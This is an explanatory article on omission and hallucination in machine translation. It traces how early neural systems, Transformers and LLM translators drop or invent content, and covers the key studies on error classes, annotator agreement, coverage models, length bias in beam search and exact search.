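# Omission and hallucination in machine translation, from early neural systems to large language models

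## What are omission and hallucination in machine translation?

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one human language into another. Since about 2016, most machine translation has used neural networks, whose output usually reads well. It can still differ from the source text in two ways that are hard to notice from the translation alone. An omission is source content that is missing from the translation without good reason. A hallucination is content in the translation that the source does not support, from one invented detail to a sentence unrelated to the source.

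Older systems also made serious errors, but they tended to produce awkward sentences, which put readers on their guard. Neural output is rarely awkward enough to alert readers. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), this fluency makes hallucinations dangerous because users may believe them.

### How the systems produce a sentence

A phrase-based system, the standard kind before neural networks, uses a large table that software compiles from human translations. The table lists short runs of words in one language, with the possible translations of each and a probability for each translation. To translate a sentence, the system splits it into phrases, picks a stored translation for each, and arranges them in an order that a statistical model of the target language rates as likely. The system must account for every source word before the output is complete,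 so it cannot skip the second half of a sentence, although a word can still be lost if the stored translation omits it.

An encoder-decoder translator is a neural network that is trained on translated sentence pairs and only translates. Software first cuts the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that represents it in context. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time until it produces an end marker. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a typical system on German and English, with about 77 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It used beam search, a common procedure that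 keeps several partial translations at each step, in this case five, to find one with a high overall probability.

An LLM translator is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, that a user prompts or a developer trains further to translate. It has learned to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, only a small part of which consists of translations. The prompt contains the source sentence and an instruction such as "Translate into German", and the model continues the text. The most likely continuation is a translation, but the model may also add comments or decline the task, which Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, count among the "overgenerations" of such models.

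Both neural kinds assign a probability to a whole translation in the same way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence (for an LLM translator, the whole prompt) and $y$ is the translation, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given", and $\prod$ means the terms are multiplied together. If the tokens of a three-token output have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole output has a probability of 0.36.

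Each term in the formula depends on the source and on the output so far, and their relative influence can vary. The formula doesn't require every source token to have a counterpart in the translation or every output token to correspond to something in the source. A phrase-based system records which source words it has covered, whereas a neural system relies only on patterns learned in training, which are usually good enough.

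### What the failures look like

Evaluators traditionally rate a translation for adequacy, which is how much of the source meaning it keeps, and fluency, which is how naturally it reads. In W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for translation quality, the nearest term to adequacy is accuracy, which means that the target text reflects the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", apart from differences that the translation's specifications authorise. A reader can judge fluency without knowing the source language, but judging adequacy requires comparing the two texts.

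Take an invented German sentence, "Am Montag gab die Ärztin dem Patienten zwei Tabletten gegen die Schmerzen", and five possible English outputs.

| Type of output | English text |
|---|---|
| Correct translation | On Monday the doctor gave the patient two tablets for the pain. |
| Omission | The doctor gave the patient tablets for the pain. |
| Small invented addition | On Monday the doctor gave the elderly patient two tablets for the pain. |
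| Detached hallucination | The museum opens at ten and has a small café. |
| Oscillatory hallucination | On Monday the doctor gave the doctor gave the doctor gave the doctor gave the pain. |

Only the last of these looks obviously wrong. The sentence about the museum would seem out of place in a medical report but might go unnoticed in a travel guide. Nothing in the English shows that the day and number are missing or that the patient's age is invented.

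The museum sentence also leaves out everything in the German, so it is a full omission as well as a full hallucination. In *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a set of real machine translations in which professional translators marked both failures, most full hallucinations were also full omissions, and vice versa.

### The standard classes

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021). The paper separates hallucinations under perturbation, which a researcher provokes by making a tiny change to the source, from natural hallucinations, which appear on unaltered text. It divides natural hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but completely inadequate, and oscillatory ones, which are inadequate and repeat a sequence of words.

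The perturbation test comes from work by Lee and colleagues in 2018, and Raunak and colleagues used a simplified version. It relies on BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a comparison text, usually a human reference translation. The test starts with a sentence that the system translates at least passably, with an adjusted BLEU above 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher adds one common word to the start of the source sentence and has the system translate it again. If the new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, the two share almost nothing, and the new translation counts as a hallucination.

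Lee and colleagues also counted overly short outputs and untranslated copies of the source as hallucinations, but Raunak and colleagues excluded both. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise treat incomplete translation, which they call "undergeneration", as a separate error.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that many fluent hallucinations keep some of the source's content, although earlier work had assumed that they bear no relation to it. In one example, the German source was a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets, especially in Stockholm, and the English output described a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. They called such cases strongly detached, and those unrelated to the source fully detached. Among translations selected for looking suspicious, 90 were strongly detached and 118 were fully detached.

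Dale and colleagues replaced this judgement with a word count that works for both omissions and hallucinations. A word-level case affects one or two words, a partial case affects at least three words but not all of them, and a full case affects every word except perhaps one or two. When a system translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", the annotators marked "amigo" as hallucinated. Vasileva and Sim describe a similar class for LLM translators, "minimally detached" overgeneration, in which an otherwise correct sentence contains a couple of plausible extra words.

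Hallucination can be hard to separate from ordinary mistranslation, since a wrong word is also, in a sense, unsupported by the source. Dale and colleagues asked annotators whether a suspect word and the source word it might come from belong to the same broad category of meaning, whether they have a semantic connection, and whether the annotator can think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. If all three answers are no, the word is a hallucination. By this test, "Tuesday" for "Montag" is a mistranslation, and "elderly", which corresponds to nothing in the German, is a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues make much the same distinction, treating a wrong name or date as a failed attempt to translate something in the source.

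Some papers use these terms differently. The error scheme in *LQM* (2026) lists addition and hallucination as separate errors, so the elderly patient could count as an addition and the museum as a hallucination. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) defines hallucination more broadly, to include any failure to follow the translation instruction. Because definitions differ, two papers can correctly report very different hallucination rates for the same system.

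### Unfaithful is different from false

For chatbots, a hallucination usually means a false statement about the world, but a translation is judged against its source text. QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), a draft of an error scheme for translators, calls agreement with the source "accuracy" and agreement with the facts "verity". A car manual that describes a feature the car does not have contains a verity error, whatever language it is in.

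A translation can be true and still contain a hallucination. Vasileva and Sim give the example of an English sentence about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", which an LLM translated into Dutch as North Korea's programme. North Korea may well be the right country, but the English sentence doesn't name one, so they class the insertion as a hallucination, one that could be politically sensitive in some settings.

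A translation can also be faithful to its source and still be false. If a source text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a good translation does too, and a system that silently changed the city to Paris would produce a true sentence but a bad translation. A person or a program therefore has to compare the output with the source to determine whether it contains a hallucination, because fact-checking the output cannot settle this.

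### Where good practice ends and error begins

Human translators also omit and add material, and good ones do so deliberately. Such additions are called explicitation. *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation* (Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat, 2023) traces the idea to the linguists Vinay and Darbelnet, who described it in 1958 as introducing details that are implicit in the source but clear from the context or situation. In 1986, Blum-Kulka proposed that translations tend to be more explicit than comparable texts that are not translations. In the 1990s, Klaudy identified "pragmatic" explicitation, which supplies background knowledge that the original readers share and the new readers lack. For example, French readers know who Dominique de Villepin is, but English readers may not, so a translator may write "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin".

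Judged by word count alone, that is a partial hallucination. LLM translators sometimes make similar additions. Vasileva and Sim found Italian output that expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales", and output that translated "Al's was around the corner" using the Italian for "Al's shop", so that readers don't have to work out what "Al's" is. They regard both as good translation.

Translators can legitimately leave out some source content. QTLaunchPad gives the example of a text explaining that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator into Hungarian would drop the explanation, because every educated reader there already knows it. Languages also differ in which words they need. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, showed a language expert a German translation that had turned "in the next few days" into "in the next days", and the expert saw nothing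 wrong with it. But another expert judged that information was missing from an English translation that had dropped the Chinese for "at present" from a sentence about applications received so far.

Professional bodies use a translation's purpose to tell a translator's choices from errors. NAATI's *Hungarian List of Error Categories* (2021), from the Australian body that certifies translators, penalises "unjustified omission". Its example is a passage on soil carbon translated without the clause saying that the rate of change drops to zero after 35 years. The American Translators Association (ATA) accepts that how freely a translator may work depends on the text's type and purpose, but it allows no omissions or additions of meaning in its exam passages, which are mostly factual. W3C's definition of accuracy leaves the matter to the specifications for each job.

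Vamvas and Sennrich propose a test that doesn't involve a client. A translation covers its source properly when it uses as little information as possible but as much as necessary. If deleting a phrase from the source would make the translation fit it better, the translation has probably omitted that phrase. If deleting words from the translation would make it convey the source better, those words are an addition. This test is easier to automate than one based on purpose, but it doesn't account for the audience, which is the reason for explaining who de Villepin is.

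Context can also change how an insertion is judged. If the sentence before the one about the missile programme had named North Korea, the Dutch translator's insertion would fit Vinay and Darbelnet's description of explicitation. An annotator who sees single sentences and one who sees the whole document could therefore reasonably mark the same words differently.

### Scores and annotators

Automatic scores do not resolve any of this. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so an invented "elderly" lowers the score only slightly, and a helpful explanation lowers it as much as an invention of the same length. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) states that traditional scores like BLEU do not capture hallucinations and omissions. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation against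 its source and a reference, so it can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

Human error annotation under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is more informative. Annotators mark each error in the text and record its type and severity, with omission and addition both classed as accuracy errors. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the largest study of its kind at the time, professional translators with access to the full documents annotated more than 100,000 translated segments. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that their judgements varied, with agreement between pairs of annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, but that agreement was better than under other rating methods.

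How well annotators agree depends heavily on how severe the error is. Guerreiro and colleagues had two translators label the same 400 outputs and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 for full detachment, where the output is wholly unrelated to the source, 0.86 for oscillation, and 0.73 for incomplete translation. It was only 0.45 for strong detachment, where the output still reflects part of the source. Counts of partly unrelated outputs therefore depend a good deal more on who labels them than counts of wholly unrelated ones, which are fairly reliable.

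Smaller errors are no easier to agree on. When Vamvas and Sennrich asked pairs of language experts whether a highlighted phrase was badly translated, their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 for English–German and 0.45 for Chinese–English. Agreement dropped to 0.32 and 0.13 on the follow-up question of what was wrong with the translation or what had caused the false alarm.

Translators also disagree about which additions are legitimate. Han and colleagues showed possible explicitations from French, Polish and Spanish to three translators each. At least one translator accepted 420 of them as genuine, but two or more accepted only 227, even though agreement (kappa) was around 0.7. Clearer instructions would probably help with some of this. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* reports that the omission label can be ambiguous for annotators of East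 Asian languages when they have no detailed guidelines.

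## What did early studies of neural translation find?

Google, the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization all took up neural translation around 2016, after neural systems had outscored phrase-based ones on public benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly used news text in languages with plenty of training data. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested what happened under less favourable conditions. They compared neural and phrase-based systems on six points:

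- text from an unfamiliar field
- small amounts of training data
- rare words
- long sentences
- word alignment, meaning which source word each output word corresponds to
- beam search

"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" (2017) tested six challenges and described a seventh without testing it, the difficulty of explaining why a neural system chooses a particular word. Another group repeated the six tests with large language models in 2024.

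The neural systems of 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one token at a time. An attention mechanism weighted each source token at every output step, so the decoder could draw more on some parts of the source than on others.

### Text from an unfamiliar field

For the first test, Koehn and Knowles took five collections of German sentences with English translations: European law, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They trained one neural and one phrase-based system on each collection, and another pair on all five together. They tested every system on all five kinds of text. For the systems trained on a single collection, the table gives the BLEU score (here on a scale from 0 to 100) on the same kind of text and the average score on the other four.

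| Trained on | Same kind, neural | Same kind, phrase-based | Other four, neural | Other four, phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 34.4 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Medical | 39.4 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Software | 42.1 | 39.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Koran | 15.9 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 12.4 |

When the test text came from the same collection as the training text, the neural and phrase-based systems had fairly similar scores. On out-of-domain text, which is a kind of text not found in the training data, the phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test text. When trained on medical documents and tested on law, for example, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2.

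A BLEU score of 10.2 is also very low, and neither translation would have been much use to a lawyer. But the two kinds of system failed in different ways. One example is how they translated the German subtitle "Schaue um dich herum." ("Look around you.")

| Trained on | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
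| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself . |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you . |

Koehn and Knowles found that the neural output was often both fluent and completely unrelated to the source. Readers can tell that something has gone wrong in three of the phrase-based outputs because they contain untranslated German words, but "Take heed of your own souls" has no such sign of an error. The neural medical system produced what looks like the title of an administrative document, complete with a reference number. There were exceptions to this pattern, since the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" is not English and the phrase-based "And you see" is fluent but has the wrong meaning. Koehn and Knowles were particularly concerned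 about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text.

### Too little training data

A neural system could produce the same kind of output when it had seen too few translations. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English–Spanish systems on a collection of about 386 million English words, then on half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024, or under 400,000 words. With the smallest share, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7 when both had a sixteenth of the data, and by 31.1 to 28.4 when both had all of it.

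The first sentence of the test set was "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". After training on 1/1024 of the data, the neural system translated it as "Un órgano de coordinación para el anuncio de libre determinación", or "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination", which is reasonably fluent Spanish but unrelated to the source. With 1/512 of the data, the output mentioned a strategy and an election but added the leaves of Ohio. With 1/64, the only serious error was "Syrian" in place of "Republican". With 1/32, the system translated the sentence correctly.

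The errors shrank gradually from a sentence wholly unrelated to the English to one wrong word. The Spanish read reasonably well in both the first and last versions, so a reader who knew no English would have had little reason to trust the last one more.

### Missing words and short outputs

Koehn and Knowles made an early count of omissions in their test of rare words. They compared a neural and a phrase-based German–English system with the same overall quality score on news text (34.5 BLEU). Alignment software linked each source word to the corresponding output words, and a source word with no link counted as deleted. Of 64,379 source words, the neural system deleted an estimated 3,769 (5.9%) and the phrase-based system 2,274 (3.5%).

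Some of those deletions were probably harmless, because German and English do not need the same words, and others may be mistakes by the alignment software. Both systems translated the same text, so the gap of about 1,500 words is more informative than either total, though freer wording by the neural system may account for part of it. Both systems dropped very common and very rare words more often than those in between, and verbs and adjectives more often than nouns.

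The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of the words that had never appeared in its training data, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. But its mistakes were harder to spot. One German sentence used the rare verb "einkesselte" to say that police had surrounded a man. The phrase-based system left the verb in German, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed" him.

Early neural systems lost more content when translating long sentences. Koehn and Knowles grouped news sentences by length and translated them from English into Spanish. The neural system did better than the phrase-based system up to about 60 tokens, and worse beyond that. On sentences of 80 tokens or more, the neural output was only 0.859 times as long as the reference translation, while the phrase-based output was 1.024 times as long. A concise translation can be shorter than the reference without losing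 anything, but BLEU also dropped sharply for these sentences, and Koehn and Knowles attributed the drop to the short output.

Beam search could shorten translations too. A wider beam keeps more partial translations at each step, which in a phrase-based system usually improves the result or at least does no harm. When Koehn and Knowles widened the beam in neural systems for eight language pairs, quality rose to a peak and then fell in almost every case. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Beyond the peak, the main problem was that translations became shorter, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole output. Adjusting the scores for length helped in most cases but did not remove the decline.

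Attention weights were an unreliable guide to which source words a system had translated, and so to which words it had missed. Koehn and Knowles compared the source word with the most attention at each step against the word that alignment software picked. The two agreed between 72% and 78% of the time in five of the six translation directions tested, but only 14.9% of the time for German–English. The German–English translations were still good, but in the example examined, the attention was apparently one position off throughout.

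Koehn and Knowles thought that many of these problems reflected the same weakness in neural systems, which coped badly with conditions that differed from those in training. An unusual sentence, a shortage of examples or an unlikely first word during beam search could each create such a difference. This idea suggested where to look for solutions, but their experiments did not isolate a cause.

### The domain test with a newer design

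In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, a network that uses attention throughout and does not have to read tokens in order. It quickly replaced recurrent networks like those in the earlier tests. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether Transformers had the same weakness on unfamiliar text. They trained a standard Transformer and a phrase-based system on about 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medical documents, then tested both on medical text and on the other four kinds of text that Koehn and Knowles had used, though with different test sentences.

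Neural translation was no longer at a disadvantage when judged by BLEU alone. The Transformer scored 61.5 on medical text, and the phrase-based system scored 58.4. On the four unfamiliar kinds of text, they averaged 11.7 and 11.8 respectively.

Human judgement gave a different result. An annotator rated 100 randomly chosen translations from each system for each kind of text, seeing the source when judging adequacy but not when judging fluency. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural translations and 4% of the phrase-based ones were hallucinations. On medical text, 2% of the neural translations and 1% of the phrase-based ones were.

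The phrase-based translations of unfamiliar text kept more of the meaning than the neural ones but read badly. The annotator found 2% of the phrase-based translations from the Koran fluent, compared with 36% of the neural ones. Two systems with the same BLEU score could therefore pose quite different risks to a reader.

Some of the neural output contained medical language that was not in the source. Given "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"), the Transformer produced a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with kidney impairment. Another output kept part of the source. The German sentence stated that production in Turkey amounted to 1.3% of Chinese production, and the output compared it with "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells to manufacture medicines, so a collection of medical texts could well contain the phrase.

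Müller and colleagues also tested whether the unfamiliar texts were simply hard to translate. A Transformer trained on all five kinds of text averaged 35.4 on the same four test sets, compared with 11.7 for the one trained only on medical text, so the low scores came mainly from the mismatch between training and test texts. Unknown words could not explain all of the difficulty. The medical training data lacked about 20% of the words in the software test set and about 18% of those in the subtitles, yet the medical Transformer scored 17.1 on software and only 3.4 on subtitles.

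The manual rating was small, and the paper's main author did it. The author did not know which system had produced each translation, but neural and phrase-based output can be easy to tell apart, so blinding offers limited protection. Human reference translations, mixed in as a check, had a hallucination rate of 2% by this definition, the same as the neural system's rate on medical text. The difference between 35% and 4% is much too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on 400 translations. But it depends on a broad definition of hallucination, which includes fluent mistranslations as well as sentences unrelated to the source. The remedies that Müller and colleagues tried reduced the 35% rate to 29% at best.

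### One extra word

Both domain tests used text that the systems had never learned to handle. Lee and colleagues devised the perturbation test to find out whether a tiny change to a sentence that a system already translated acceptably could have a similar effect. They described the resulting translations in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) as "completely untethered from the source material".

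According to an online summary of their paper, *Hallucination*, the researchers gathered 100 very common tokens, 100 mid-frequency ones, 100 rare ones and some punctuation marks. They inserted one of these at the beginning, somewhere in the middle, just before the end or at the end of a German sentence, then looked for new translations that shared almost nothing with the old ones.

The researchers could trigger a hallucination in 73% of the sentences in a standard news test set when a recurrent network used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. With beam search, the figure fell to 48%. A small Transformer, with two layers and slightly lower translation quality than the recurrent systems, had a rate of 15%.

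These percentages come from deliberately trying many insertions to find ones that cause trouble. A sentence that breaks under one insertion may survive all the others, and a typing error amounts to just one. The 73% therefore indicates how widespread the weakness was among sentences, not the share of ordinary translations that went wrong. Changing only the search procedure lowered the rate from 73% to 48%, so it was not a fixed property of the trained network.

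### Google Translate's prophecies

Users of Google Translate were also finding failures. In April 2017, the linguist Mark Liberman posted *What a tangled web they weave* on Language Log, listing the service's English translations of a short string of Japanese characters repeated more and more times. The translations began with "Juice", "News" and "Auspicious", followed by lines of gibberish and then "It is a good thing to see and do."

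Liberman's colleague Geoffrey Pullum found the pattern alarming because it was so erratic. Repeating a pair of Thai characters 18 to 24 times always gave "This is how it is supposed to be", but repeating it 25 times gave something else. In Language Log's *Electric sheep*, Liberman explained that a recurrent network trained on a vast amount of text can turn meaningless input into complex output that resembles its training text. He added in the comments that a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of the strange results, but he thought it unwise to assume that more normal-looking text was safe.

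The story reached a larger audience in July 2018, when Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that some of Google Translate's output sounded like religious prophecy. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and then mentioned the end times and the return of Jesus. Repeating "ag" in Somali produced references to cubits, Deuteronomy and the "sons of Gershon". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quoted an output saying that Gershon's descendants in the tribe numbered 150,000, but gave the source language as Irish.

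People on Twitter blamed ghosts and demons, and some Reddit users suspected that the text came from private emails. Google spokesperson Justin Burr told Motherboard that the service learns from translations on the web and has no access to private messages. He called the results "a function of inputting nonsense into the system". The inputs in these examples were nonsense, but that doesn't explain why the output was fluent English. The German sentence that Koehn and Knowles used was also ordinary, not nonsense.

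Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural translation system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs", because almost all of its training data does. He said that if the input is very different from the training data, the output may still be fluent but have no connection to the input.

Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies, speaking for himself, suggested that the religious tone came from the Bible. Google may have used it for training because it exists in a great many languages, while Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively little translated text. The system might then produce pieces of scripture when it had no better basis for a translation. Motherboard found some support for this in Somali outputs that resembled particular passages, including one in Exodus about a hundred cubits and one in Numbers about the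 sons of Gershon. Burr would not say whether the training data included religious texts, so the explanation, though plausible, is unconfirmed.

After Motherboard showed Google one of the prophecies, that translation disappeared from the service, but Google may not have fixed the underlying problem. A month earlier, Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) had noted that old examples often stopped working, apparently because further training had changed which inputs produced which strange outputs.

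### How often ordinary text was affected

People got the prophecies from a real commercial service by deliberately entering meaningless text, and nobody counted how many normal sentences it got wrong. The laboratory studies counted errors, but mostly in systems that were small or deliberately mismatched to the text. A commercial provider would not normally train a general translator on medical documents alone. The system that Koehn and Knowles trained on all five collections translated "Schaue um dich herum" correctly. Their count of deleted words is closer to normal use because it came from a strong system translating the kind of news text it was built for.

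Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, looked for unrelated sentences under less extreme conditions. They built 36 systems, half neural and half phrase-based, to translate from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian into English. They trained some on large general collections (from 1.4 million segments for Korean to 51 million for Russian), some only on transcripts of TED talks, and some on both. All 36 systems translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

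Software then flagged outputs that were fluent but had little in common with the reference translation. To set the limit, Martindale and colleagues paired reference sentences at random and chose a score that 99% of these mismatched pairs fell below, so a flagged output was about as far from its reference as an unrelated sentence would be. One Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young was translated as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

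Even the worst system, a neural one trained on general Chinese–English text, had a rate below 2% (fewer than 40 of the 1,982 segments). The true rate may have been lower, because the software tended to overestimate fluency. Neural systems still had consistently higher rates than phrase-based ones. Further training on TED talks lowered their rates, much more for Chinese than for Korean.

At least two differences help explain why this figure is lower than the 35% that Müller and colleagues reported. Most of Martindale and colleagues' systems were trained on data that was broader or closer to the test data. Their software also flagged only translations that departed almost entirely from the reference, whereas Müller and colleagues included any inadequate translation that read fairly well. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed. Martindale and colleagues'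 neural systems were also recurrent networks built for research, so the rate below 2% does not measure the performance of Google Translate or any other commercial service.

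## Why do neural translators leave source content out?

A neural translator can finish a sentence at any point by producing an end marker, whereas a phrase-based system must account for every source word. The neural translator leaves content out if it skips part of the source or produces the end marker too early. Researchers have looked for the causes in how the systems keep track of the source, in how probabilities combine over a sentence, and in the human translations the systems learn from.

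### No record of what has been translated

*Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a phrase-based system's record of translated words as a list with one entry per source word. For a four-word sentence, the list starts as {0, 0, 0, 0}. Translating the second and third words as one phrase changes it to {0, 1, 1, 0}, and the translation is complete only when the list is {1, 1, 1, 1}. The system also can't translate a word twice, because it may only use words whose entry is still 0.

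Early neural systems did not track which source words they had already translated. Their attention mechanism kept no record of the weights it had given to the source words at earlier steps, so a word could receive a large weight several times or never. In one Chinese sentence, a system translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "were forced to".

Tu and colleagues added a record, which they called a coverage vector. In its simpler form, it is a running total of the attention that each source word has received:

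$$C_{i,j} = C_{i-1,j} + \frac{1}{\Phi_j}\,\alpha_{i,j}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that source word $j$ receives at output step $i$, and $C_{i,j}$ is the word's coverage after that step, starting from 0. $\Phi_j$ is the network's estimate of how many output words source word $j$ will produce. If the estimate is 2 and the word receives attention of 0.9 at one step and 0.7 at another, its coverage is $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8$.

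The attention mechanism takes each source word's running total of attention, called its coverage, as an extra input at the next step. In training, the network can learn to give less attention to words with high coverage. The other words then receive more, because the weights at each step add up to 1. A more complex version replaces the running total with a small recurrent network that keeps ten numbers for each source word.

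The researchers trained their systems on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. The average BLEU score was 28.3 without coverage, 29.9 with the running total and 30.1 with the ten-number version. Two people who checked the translations of 200 sentences found that the original system had wrongly left 25.0% of the source words untranslated, often because it had skipped whole clauses of long sentences. The ten-number version reduced this to 16.7%, and reduced unnecessary repetition from 4.5% of source words to 2.7%.

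The missing record was therefore part of the problem, but two thirds of the omissions remained. One reason is that a neural coverage vector only influences attention, so the system can still produce the end marker while some words have low totals. Attention is an unreliable guide to which words a system has translated. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because the encoder's numbers for each word also carry information about the rest of the sentence. When they trained the network to make each word's total attention match its estimate, the translations got worse.

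A system that restores an omitted clause can still mistranslate it. One Chinese sentence contained a player's scoring average, news of his recent surgery, and his team's record of 4 wins and 8 losses in the meantime. The original system omitted the team's record. The system with coverage included it, but translated it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8".

### How a shorter translation can win

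A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Suppose a complete translation has ten words and the system has written six, each with a probability of 0.8. The end marker now has a probability of 0.3, and the correct seventh word has 0.5. The last three words would have 0.8 each, and the end marker after them 0.99. Stopping after six words gives a total probability of about 0.079, while the complete translation has about 0.066, so a search for the most probable translation would prefer the one missing four words.

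| Output | Calculation | Probability | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after six words | 0.8⁶ × 0.3 | 0.079 | −0.36 |
| Complete | 0.8⁶ × 0.5 × 0.8³ × 0.99 | 0.066 | −0.25 |

The truncated output has the higher total probability, even though the seventh word was more likely than the end marker. A system that takes the likeliest token at each step would write the seventh word and complete the sentence. Beam search with a width of two would keep both versions, compare their total probabilities and return the truncated one, so a more thorough search can produce a worse translation.

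The last column shows a common correction, which divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens (7 and 11, counting the end marker). Values closer to zero are better, so the complete translation now scores better.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the problem as a budget, in which the probability of stopping at any point sets a minimum that every longer translation has to beat. For one English sentence, the empty translation (just an end marker) had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation fell below that by its third token. A beam of ordinary width still avoided the empty translation, because the end marker ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens and the search discarded it immediately. A beam of 1,000 would have kept it.

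One explanation is label bias, a weakness of models that write one token at a time. The probabilities of all the possible continuations of a partial translation must add up to 1, so if the model has given the partial translation too much probability, nothing that comes later can correct this. The end marker is the extreme case because nothing follows it.

Murray and Chiang tested the effect of beam width on a Russian–English system. When they widened the beam from 10 to 1,000, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, the output shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. When they added a fixed bonus to the score for each word, BLEU was 26.5 at width 10 and 25.7 at width 1,000. Dividing the score by length worked almost as well, so most of the drop in BLEU from wide beams came from short output.

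Even after dividing by length, a truncated translation can score higher than a complete one. Suppose that the last three words in the worked example are as uncertain as the seventh, with probabilities of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The complete translation then averages −0.37, and the truncated one averages −0.36. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, argue that this effect is general, because an average improves whenever a system drops words that are less probable than the rest. Such words often have many possible translations, which split the probability between them.

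The end marker becomes less probable when content is missing, which normally prevents such omissions. Shao and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with an artificial language. But the penalty did not grow in proportion to the amount of missing text, so leaving out a whole difficult sentence could still improve the score.

### Exact search and the empty translation

Beam search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, so it can miss the model's most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search method that is guaranteed to find that translation. It starts with the probability of the translation that beam search found, then works through the alternatives, abandoning each partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one so far. This is safe because adding tokens can only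 lower a translation's probability. The method is too slow for everyday use, but Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set with a standard Transformer.

| Search method | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

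The most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was usable largely because it missed these empty translations. With a larger Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

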